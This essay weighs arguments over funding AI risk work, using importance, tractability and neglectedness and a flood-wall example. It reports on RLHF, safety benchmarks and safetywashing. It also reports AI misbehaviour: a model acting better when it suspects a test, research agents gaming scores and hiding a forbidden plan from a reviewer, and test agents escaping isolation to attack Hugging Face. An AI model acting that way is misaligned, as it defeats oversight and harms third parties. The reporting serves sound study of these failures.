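# Neglectedness and tractability of AI risk work: is preparation justified without clear short-term payoff?

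## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

AI risk work is research, policy work and field-building meant to make catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) less likely or less severe. The most extreme danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has happened, and perhaps none ever will. Most of the intended benefit therefore comes from prevention, which nobody can observe in advance and which is hard to credit to anyone afterwards.

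Critics conclude that money and talent should go where people can measure results. Defenders answer that rare but severe risks warrant preparation, especially when few people are preparing. Governments face a similar problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

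### What AI risk work consists of

Technical research makes up much of the field. Developers train a modern AI system on huge quantities of text and then reward or penalise its outputs, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can surprise them. Researchers therefore look for ways to give a system the goals its developers intend, and to limit the damage if that fails. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several lines of this research. In one, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can assess answers the judge could not have checked alone. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to find out how it reaches its decisions. Researchers working on control confine a model to a restricted environment, or plant fake credentials there that set off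 an alarm if the model accesses them.

Evaluation researchers test a model in artificial situations and record what it can do and what it tends to do, for instance whether it lets people shut it down. Policy specialists work on company safety rules, auditing standards, liability law, controls on advanced chips and international agreements. Training programmes, many of them fellowships, bring new researchers into the field.

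Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) map the research more broadly in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They divide it into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and societal resilience. Resilience covers measures such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which make an attack harder regardless of what information a model provides. It became a separate area in the 2026 edition because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

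AI risk work has a different aim from fixing faults in today's products. OpenAI once released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users and their ideas excessively, perhaps even when the ideas were reckless. An engineer who corrects such a fault can compare the model's answers before and after, and users notice the change. A researcher who studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors cannot run such a test, because those systems do not exist yet. Good results on current models are some evidence that a method will work, but 80,000 Hours cautions that current training methods might fail once people can no longer judge a model's outputs directly.

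The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. Casper and colleagues consider the science of child safety comparatively mature. Progress there is limited by too little adoption and too few common standards, and researchers can measure how often the abuse occurs. On loss of control, they ask for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may perform below its ability. But they also report that models that undermine oversight are already a major practical obstacle to safety testing, as well as an early warning of something worse. An evaluation method that works on such models is useful now and may be much more useful later. The sceptical case applies fully only to work whose value depends on averting a catastrophe that might otherwise have happened.

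### The two arguments

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Scarce money and talent should go to work with demonstrable benefits.
2. AI risk work shows little measurable benefit in the near term.
3. Other uses of the same money and talent do show such benefit.
4. Therefore AI risk work should wait, or stay small.

A short-term payoff is a benefit that people can observe and credit to the work in the near term, which here means within a few years. There is good reason to demand one, because people who measure results discover their mistakes and can stop, whereas a programme without a measure can absorb money for decades while everyone involved believes that it helps. Some sceptics go further and argue that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist, and that the missing payoff is therefore a sign that no progress is being made. The claim about better alternatives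 also has support from inside the field. According to Casper and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had applied them.

A related complaint is that discussing catastrophic risks draws attention away from harms to human rights that AI is already causing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, recounts in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks for this reason. He replied that nobody tells campaigners to drop climate change and focus on child labour, and that both camps want public oversight of AI. His reply answers the complaint fairly well for debate and legislation, but less well for budgets, because money a foundation spends on one cause is not available for the other.

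Defenders of the work argue in this way.

1. The possible harm is very large.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Work done beforehand can lower the probability or the severity of the harm.
4. Few people are doing that work.
5. Therefore society should do more of it now.

Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction-level harm. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who dispute the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours compares this to boarding a plane: a passenger who believed it had a 1% chance of crashing would want people working on its safety. The comparison shows why a 1% chance matters when the loss would be total, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right. These percentages are informed people's judgements, with nothing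 like airline crash records behind them. Bengio trusts such surveys only "to some extent" and thinks they cannot drive policy alone.

The claim that advance work helps is harder to establish. Bengio argues for a massive research effort because nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system more capable than humans would behave as its developers intend. But the need for a solution is not evidence that more researchers would find one. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people worldwide work on AI risk, while critics point out that the largest AI companies, many universities and some governments now take part.

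Defenders can grant that AI risk work shows little measurable benefit in the near term without weakening their argument, because none of their premises concerns measurable benefit. They disagree with sceptics about whether support should depend on demonstrable benefit. A sceptic can instead dispute the factual claims, by arguing that the probability is negligible or that nothing done today would change it.

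The defenders' argument also has two gaps as it stands. First, even if a danger is large and few people work on it, the next dollar may not do more good there than in a hospital, so the defenders need to compare the two. Second, they need to justify doing the work now, since the same work might be cheaper or better aimed in ten years. Bengio argues that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to establish, while nobody knows when highly capable systems will arrive. This argument supports starting early on policy more than on laboratory research.

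### The basic concepts, with a flood wall as the example

Suppose a river town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $300 million of damage. The council can spend its money on a flood wall or on a clinic whose patients it can count within a year.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance each year of a flood that does $300 million in damage is an expected loss of $3 million a year. If the wall costs $30 million, lasts thirty years and would hold back two in three such floods, it saves an expected $2 million a year. Ignoring interest, that is $60 million over its life, twice its cost. But there is about a 74% chance that no such flood comes in those thirty years. The council can make a sound decision to build the wall and still probably never see it hold back a flood, which helps explain why voters favor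 the clinic.

However, the council can learn little about the wall from years without a flood. A badly built wall that would have collapsed in the first flood would have the same record. This is the sceptics' basic worry, and calculating expected value does not remove it, because somebody still has to supply the figure of two floods in three.

Importance is how much good would come from solving a problem entirely. For the town, that is $3 million a year, plus whatever value the council puts on lives and peace of mind. The $3 million already accounts for the probability of the flood, whereas defenders of AI risk work list the size of the harm and its probability as separate premises. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and measures it partly by how much solving a problem would reduce the risk of extinction.

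Tractability is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Flooding is highly tractable if doubling the flood budget would remove half the danger, but hardly tractable if the river bank is loose sand and every wall washes away, however terrible the flood. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a highly important problem that may not be tractable. Almost two thirds of ill health worldwide results from ageing, and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to do anything about. Where success is uncertain, the organisation scores by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving all of a problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. It concedes that people who dislike risk may not value the two equally, but treats the equivalence as a good approximation.

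Neglectedness describes how few resources a problem receives. Formally, it is the percentage by which one extra dollar or worker increases those resources. If the town spends $100,000 a year on flood defence, another $10,000 is an increase of 10%; if it already spends $10 million, the same sum adds only 0.1%. Extra money usually does more good on a neglected problem because people tend to take the best opportunities first. However, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Perhaps nobody built a wall on the north bank because residents know the water never reaches it.

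Together, the three criteria give an estimate of marginal value, the good that the next dollar or worker does, which can differ widely from the average so far. The first stretch of a flood wall, at the lowest point of the bank, may stop nearly all of the floods, while another foot on top of the finished wall may stop only the flood that comes once in a thousand years, so the next dollar does far less good than the average one did. The next dollar can also do more good than the average, since a wall with one gap in it protects nobody and the money that closes the gap is worth more than all the money before it. Childhood immunisation is an extremely effective way to improve health, as 80,000 Hours remarks, but governments and large foundations already pay for so much of it that it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. By the same logic, the past record of AI risk work, good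 or bad, would not be enough to show whether the next grant is worth making.

Unlike people concerned with AI, the town can consult decades of water-level records and engineers who have built walls on other rivers. Bengio accepts that no one has a quantitative model of future advances in AI and the social and political changes around them, and that the only numbers available are therefore subjective probabilities.

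### Questions of fact and questions of value

Once people agree on what counts as a benefit and how long to wait for it, it is a question of fact whether AI risk work has produced observable benefits and whether other programmes produce more. That agreement depends partly on their values. For example, a council that judges every project after one year has in effect rejected flood walls, which may take longer to show a benefit, before hearing from any engineer.

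The rule that resources should go to demonstrable benefits is mainly a value judgement. It reflects how much a person minds spending money on something that turns out useless, compared with failing to prevent a disaster. But the case for the rule also depends on facts, because if programmes without measurable results nearly always fail, someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to adopt it.

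When defenders call the harm very large, they combine a prediction about what AI systems could do with a view about whose interests count. Even someone who gives weight only to people alive today will regard the death of all of them as an enormous loss. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist perspective, judging problems mainly by their significance for future generations, which makes extinction many times worse. It says that readers with different values can keep its method and use their own definition of scale.

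The probability of catastrophe is a question of fact, although nobody can settle it by measurement at present. Calling that probability "negligible" also requires a judgment about how low a risk must be before it can be ignored, and facts alone don't settle that. Two people may both believe in a 1% chance and disagree about whether to pay for precautions, as neighbours with the same flood map disagree about insurance. Whether work done beforehand lowers the risk is also a question of fact, and 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of its three criteria to score, because it requires a forecast while the other two mostly require measurement. Even the number of people in the field depends on whether one includes engineers who make an AI company's chatbot more reliable for paying customers, since that work may or may not make later systems safer.

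## What counts as a short-term payoff, and what AI risk work has shown

The sceptics' second premise is that AI risk work shows little measurable benefit in the near term, which can mean different things. In the river town, one critic of the flood wall might complain that the builders have spent five years laying foundations and the bank is still open, so the work has done no good yet. Another might ask, ten dry years after the wall is finished, how anyone can tell whether it has done anything. A third might accept that people enjoy walking along the top but object that this isn't flood protection.

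People who complain that AI risk work lacks a short-term payoff may mean that it has produced no benefit yet, that its benefit is hidden because a prevented disaster leaves no trace, or that it has only a side benefit, which is visible but doesn't reduce the danger that motivates the work.

A single well-documented success refutes the claim that AI risk work has had no benefit. The successes and failures so far can't settle what hidden benefits the work has, so they support neither side on that question. The objection that the work has produced only side benefits depends on whether the results people measured have much to do with the risks they fear, and most of the serious disagreement is now about that.

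In debate, people tend to shift between these claims. A defender asked for results may answer that prevention is invisible, even where results exist. A sceptic shown results may reply that they are irrelevant, which is fair but abandons the claim that there were none.

### Andrew Ng's objection and its later versions

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, gave the objection its best-known form in a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars and be dying from overcrowding there in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was too far off for him to know how to work on it. He repeated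 the comparison at a San Francisco conference the next year. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to others starting committees on the question, but did not want to sit on one.

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars combines a claim that the danger is remote with a claim that nobody can do anything useful about it now. He inferred the second from the first, which is plausible for Mars because it has no population to study or plan for. The inference is weaker for AI if current systems share faults with the future systems people worry about, because researchers can study those faults now.

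Ng has since stopped relying on the argument that the risk is distant. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he multiplied three probabilities for the next hundred years: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone. Together these give 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". His figure is a hundred thousand times lower than the 1% of Belrose and Pope, who are also sceptics, though they were estimating the chance of a takeover and he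 was estimating the chance of extinction.

The multiplication is correct only if the second and third figures are probabilities given that the earlier steps have happened. A fault that gets past one company's safeguards may well get past its competitors' too, because they train their systems in similar ways. If it does, the chance that nobody raises the alarm could be far above 1%.

In the same statement, Ng asked Congress to give more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies so that they could describe realistic scenarios for AI harms, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the odds of each. That is itself AI risk work, and a sceptic who wants better estimates before spending on prevention has to fund it.

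In September 2026, after a new round of warnings from researchers and executives, Ng called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He also accused the industry of stoking the fears to win publicity and shape regulation. This accusation also goes back to his Senate statement, where he argued that large companies want rules that would keep out new competitors, and that non-profits raise funds to fight phantoms they have conjured up. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Constantin's outlet looked into the latest warnings and found people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign.

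Ng's practical advice has changed more than his tone. In 2015 he could not see how to work on dangerous AI productively. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he now accepts that AI brings real risks, including in cybersecurity, and wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems" with better testing and safeguards. He is therefore recommending much of what evaluation and control researchers do, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

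Other sceptics argue that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist, and they extend this argument to regulation. In their view, legislators cannot describe the technology they want to limit and so could only ban all AI research, and the ban would never end because nobody could do the safety research that might justify lifting it.

This argument depends on dangerous systems being very unlike present ones. Bengio replies that nobody can be sure of that, since some addition to current methods might be enough. He admits that before ChatGPT he, like most AI researchers, expected its level of ability to be decades away. His reply shows only that current systems could be early versions of dangerous ones, but that real possibility is enough to defeat the sceptic's conclusion that the research cannot help. A good deal of early work may still become obsolete. But some work, such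 as a rule that companies must report when their AI gets out of a test environment, depends very little on the design of future systems.

### Learning from human feedback

The clearest benefit so far came from a method that researchers concerned with safety developed before there were useful chatbots. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They started from the problem that programmers often cannot write down exactly what they want, and a system trained on a badly written goal will learn to meet it in ways they didn't intend.

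Their method learns the goal from people's choices, so nobody has to write it down. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. The researchers use many such choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would pick. They then train the original system to do whatever the reward model scores highly, and keep collecting choices as its behaviour changes. With about an hour of a person's time, they could teach a simulated robot a new movement, such as a backflip.

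Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, not to answer questions. The researchers had people write good answers and rank the model's answers, then used the written answers and a reward model trained on the rankings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT models also gave more truthful answers and produced less toxic text.

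So the claim of no benefit has been untenable since 2022 at the latest. But a funder who reviewed the project in 2018 and asked for a demonstrated benefit would have seen a simulated robot doing backflips, and might reasonably have stopped paying, given the usual expectation of a benefit within a few years.

The objection to this example is that the method mainly improved a product. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make a version of this objection in *Safetywashing*, which they call "business alignment". They argue that developers first replace human values with human preferences, then with preferences about tasks such as completing code, summarising documents and editing copy, so a model that scores well has become good at office work. Their figures support the objection. Among the chat models they compared, the ranking on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences,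 had a 78.7% correlation with the models' general ability. That is higher than the average correlation between different tests of general ability, which was 67.5%.

The objection is right about what raters reward, but it doesn't explain the InstructGPT result, because a model a hundred times smaller cannot have won by being more capable in general. Training gave the smaller model a strong tendency to do what the user asked, which size alone had not given the larger one. That tendency is the everyday version of what safety researchers want, but 80,000 Hours raises the question, about all current training methods, of whether it would hold in a system whose work people can't check. Most of the benefit was therefore a side benefit, and the method may also have hastened more capable systems by making chatbots worth paying for.

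In September 2026, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

### Experiments on deception and other failures

More recent experiments directly target behaviour that would be dangerous in a capable system. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, then trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 tests unlike those used in training,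 the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

That is a large drop, measured before and after the intervention. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that covert actions became rarer when the reasoning showed this awareness and more common when it did not, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model behaving better when it suspected a test.

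Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered more kinds of failure in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it instead of doing what they want.

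AI agents did the research in this experiment, with five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 working in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

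Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark therefore scores zero, which makes it harder to score well by gaming a single test.

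For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failure in nearly all of the longer conversations staged to provoke it. But they did not eliminate the failures. In the sycophancy runs that tested parts of the set-up, the agents closed between 17% and 29% of the gap.

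Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

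The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing how they scored, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates the result because the measurements are noisy. The agents' low cost may matter more than their win. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans received $150. If that holds up, a funder who pays people only for safety work with measurable results will be paying for the part that agents can do at a small fraction of the price.

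Another test used a model close to the best then available. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so some of the 65% may reflect training specific to the audit.

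The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some cases it had tried to conceal a forbidden plan from the reviewer. This resembles the reward hacking that some of the same agents were trying to remove from other models.

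Both experiments count as short-term payoffs, but they concern failures that somebody had already described and learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a concern about the rest of the field, where researchers have to judge whether an argument for a system's safety is sound without a benchmark. If agents do that work, they may produce a convincing case with a systematic error that neither they nor the humans notice. The developers would then release an unsafe system, confident that it was safe.

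### Why a better score can mislead

All these results rest on proxies, things people can measure in place of the thing they care about. Ren and colleagues examined how good the proxies are. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score by combining its results on twelve tests, weighted so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. Then they compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

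| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

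A developer can raise the scores at the top of the table by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing if the company then advertises the rise as progress on safety. They found that around half of the benchmarks they studied track general ability closely enough to allow this. This is awkward for a funder who insists on measurable results, because the results on those benchmarks would have improved without the grant. Ren and colleagues add that researchers have a reason to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work when they apply for money.

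More capable models do worse on the measures at the bottom of the table, so an improvement on them is unlikely to be a by-product of general progress. These measures are also the closest to what defenders of AI risk work fear. A low or negative correlation with general capability removes general progress as an explanation for a rising score, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that the benchmark is good.

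Safetywashing does not explain the mitigation experiments well, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after training and separately checked that its abilities had not dropped. Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can hold the model fixed in this way, but doubt that they will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular and companies compete on it.

Later studies have made the evidence less clear. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. That could mean that some are bad tests, or that a word like "bias" covers several things. The problem is easier to identify with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy on BBQ followed the models' reasoning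 ability more closely than it followed other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on R-Judge's headline metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. The link between R-Judge scores and general ability depended on the metric. It was strong (a correlation of 0.71 with a common knowledge test) when the score counted safe and unsafe records equally, and weak (0.16) when it counted only how many harmless records a model correctly cleared.

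Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about their own findings and those of Ren and colleagues. With seven models, two kinds of safety seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Correlations across a couple of dozen models can change a lot when new models are added, so the "around half" figure from 2024 may not describe the benchmarks and models of 2026.

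*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, offers some encouragement. It concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general progress would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that harm depends on how a system, its users and their circumstances interact. The same knowledge of chemistry that helps a student can help someone build a weapon. A safety score can therefore rise while the danger also rises. For example, a newer model may do better than an older one on every ordinary test and still be more dangerous, because the older one could not help with a weapon at all.

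### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a serious failure happened outside the laboratory. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

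METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own inquiry the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to find out how the test was being scored.

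Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the incident as a pivotal example of the potential for "catastrophic damage" when he called for slower development in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. In August, Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk its own models pose from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic was assessing itself, and Ng would add that it has commercial reasons to sound worried.

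The attack counts against the claim that safety researchers study imaginary problems. The agents pursued a score in ways their developers did not want, which Chen and colleagues call reward hacking, and did so on a scale that harmed another company. The attack also bears on Ng's calculation that there is a less than 1% chance that other leading systems would fail to spot a rogue one and raise the alarm. Here, hundreds of agents joined in. But they all belonged to one company, which is not quite the case Ng had in mind, and nothing about the attack suggests that they were trying to harm people, let alone everyone. Ng could fairly classify it as a cybersecurity problem, which he accepts as real. He and the defenders would then disagree about extinction but agree that somebody should pay for better containment.

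It is much harder to say whether earlier safety work had made such failures rarer or milder. OpenAI had taken part in the anti-scheming experiment only ten months before, and the fall from 13% to 0.4% was not a general cure. But nobody ran the same agents without safety training, so nobody knows whether there would otherwise have been a worse attack or more attacks. The containment plainly failed, and the company that ran the agents took a week after the attack ended to identify them as the likely source.

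The benefit is easier to see in the response to the attack. When the attack came to light, METR, an outside body with experience testing AI agents, was able to examine what the agents had done and their reasoning, and it published its account within about six weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training in August while it strengthened its safeguards. This response came too late to prevent the July attack, but it may help prevent another. It relied on people who had learned to evaluate AI agents before the attack.

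Incidents like this also give AI risk work something to measure besides benchmark scores. A developer can count how often its agents exceed their limits, then change the training or containment and count again. The counts would still be hard to interpret, because companies may not notice or disclose every case, and because more capable agents running in larger numbers will produce more incidents even if each agent behaves better than its predecessors.

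## What neglectedness means and how neglected AI risk work is

Defenders of AI risk work say few people are doing it, and infer that another worker or dollar would achieve a lot. The inference holds only if extra help becomes less valuable as a field grows. It also depends on figures that have changed quickly since 2022, so an argument from neglectedness that was sound then may be much weaker now.

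### How the three criteria combine

A donor wants to know how much good the next dollar will do. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* writes 80,000 Hours' three criteria as fractions whose product is exactly that quantity:

good done per extra dollar =
(good done per percent of the problem solved)
× (percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources)
× (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

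The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them leaves good done per extra dollar, because "percent of the problem solved" and "percent increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel.

The river town loses an expected $3 million a year to floods, so removing 1% of the danger is worth $30,000 a year. If a 1% rise in the flood budget removes 0.2% of the danger and the town spends $100,000 a year, an extra dollar raises the budget by 0.001% and averts $6 of damage ($30,000 × 0.2 × 0.001). Another town has the same floods and the same tractability but already spends $10 million a year. There, an extra dollar raises the budget by only 0.00001% and averts six cents of damage.

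If a field spends R dollars, one more dollar increases its spending by 100/R percent. Neglectedness is therefore proportional to 1/R, so doubling spending halves neglectedness.

### Why neglect matters only if returns diminish

The two towns differ so much because the example gave them the same tractability. If instead every dollar built the same length of wall, and equal lengths prevented equal damage, the next dollar would do equal good in both towns. The formula would still give the right answer, but only because tractability would no longer be equal. A 1% increase in spending is $100,000 in the town that spends more and $1,000 in the other, so it would solve a hundred times as much of the problem in the first town, which cancels the difference in neglectedness.

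The same point in symbols: let V be the value of solving the whole problem and S(R) the share of it solved when the field spends R. The next dollar is worth V × S′(R), where S′(R) is the extra share that one more dollar solves. The three-factor formula multiplies and divides this by R:

V × S′(R) = V × [R × S′(R)] × (1/R)

The part in square brackets is tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress, then S′(R) equals k/R for some constant k. Tractability is then k at every level of spending, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the size of the field. If progress instead rises with the square root of spending, the next dollar buys a tenth as much progress in a field 100 times as large, compared with a hundredth under logarithmic returns. If returns increase with spending,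 the next dollar buys more progress in the larger field.

80,000 Hours thinks, on theoretical and empirical grounds, that diminishing returns are the norm and are most likely logarithmic. It accepts that returns might increase while a field is very small, but thinks this is more common within a single organisation than across a whole problem.

People who score the three criteria by feel can easily count neglectedness twice, once directly and once in their sense of how easy progress would be, since progress often seems easy because few people have tried. 80,000 Hours used to score tractability qualitatively, but according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it later redefined tractability as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling might cut the damage by 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy, and perhaps by another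 1% where progress is slow.

### When neglect misleads

The essay *Against neglectedness* treats the cancelling as a flaw. It argues that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros and get the same product. It adds that tractability is undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, because the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase.

However, people can estimate the quantities that cancel. Hardly anyone could say what share of the danger from AI another $1,000 would remove, but an experienced researcher can form some view of what the field would achieve with twice as many people. Division by zero also doesn't matter much in practice, because 80,000 Hours assumes that somebody is already spending at least $1 million on any given problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

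A more serious complaint is that neglectedness is only indirect evidence that the best opportunities are still open, and a funder who can inspect the opportunities doesn't need such evidence. *Against neglectedness* objects to 80,000 Hours listing the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year on climate change as an argument against working on it. The essay says no entrepreneur would treat a large injection of cash into an area as a reason to stay out. That overstates the case, since entrepreneurs do worry about crowded markets, but they look at what competitors sell before giving up.

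Funders can sometimes find good opportunities in crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found and supported work on computational protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. Defenders of the neglectedness criterion reply that every neglected field is part of some crowded one, so the grant shows only that Open Philanthropy found a neglected part. They add that inspecting a project won't reveal whether another donor would have funded it anyway, in which case the grant merely frees that donor's money for something else. This is a good reason to ask about other funders, though what they are about to do matters more than what they have spent so far.

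In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023), Linda Linsefors proposes judging how neglected solutions are, instead of problems. She notes that governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but very little of that money goes to finding food sources that would survive a nuclear winter. The neglect of a solution can be hard to judge, though. One of her examples was preserving rainforests, which she thought only a few organisations worked on, but a reader who knew climate philanthropy replied that almost nothing else in that field is as well funded.

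Another reply to Linsefors defended the broader categories that 80,000 Hours uses. Someone choosing a career can plan to work on a problem for ten or twenty years, but the best solution will probably change several times in that period. This reason for using broad categories doesn't apply to a donor making a two-year grant.

Neglect can also have a good explanation. One of Linsefors's readers, who works in biotechnology, described a company that seemed to have almost no competitors because few others used its kind of molecule to detect substances. But its customers only wanted the substance detected, which many companies could do. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good are likely to solve the problem. For AI, the answer depends on the problem. A company has a strong reason to fix a fault that annoys its users. It has less reason to fix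 one that would appear only in a later system, or would mostly harm people who are not its customers.

Some researchers, including Andrew Ng in 2015, stayed away from AI risk work because they saw nothing useful to do. If they were right, that would count against the work. The recent arrival of thousands of outside researchers makes the field less neglected, but it also suggests that many competent people now see problems they can work on.

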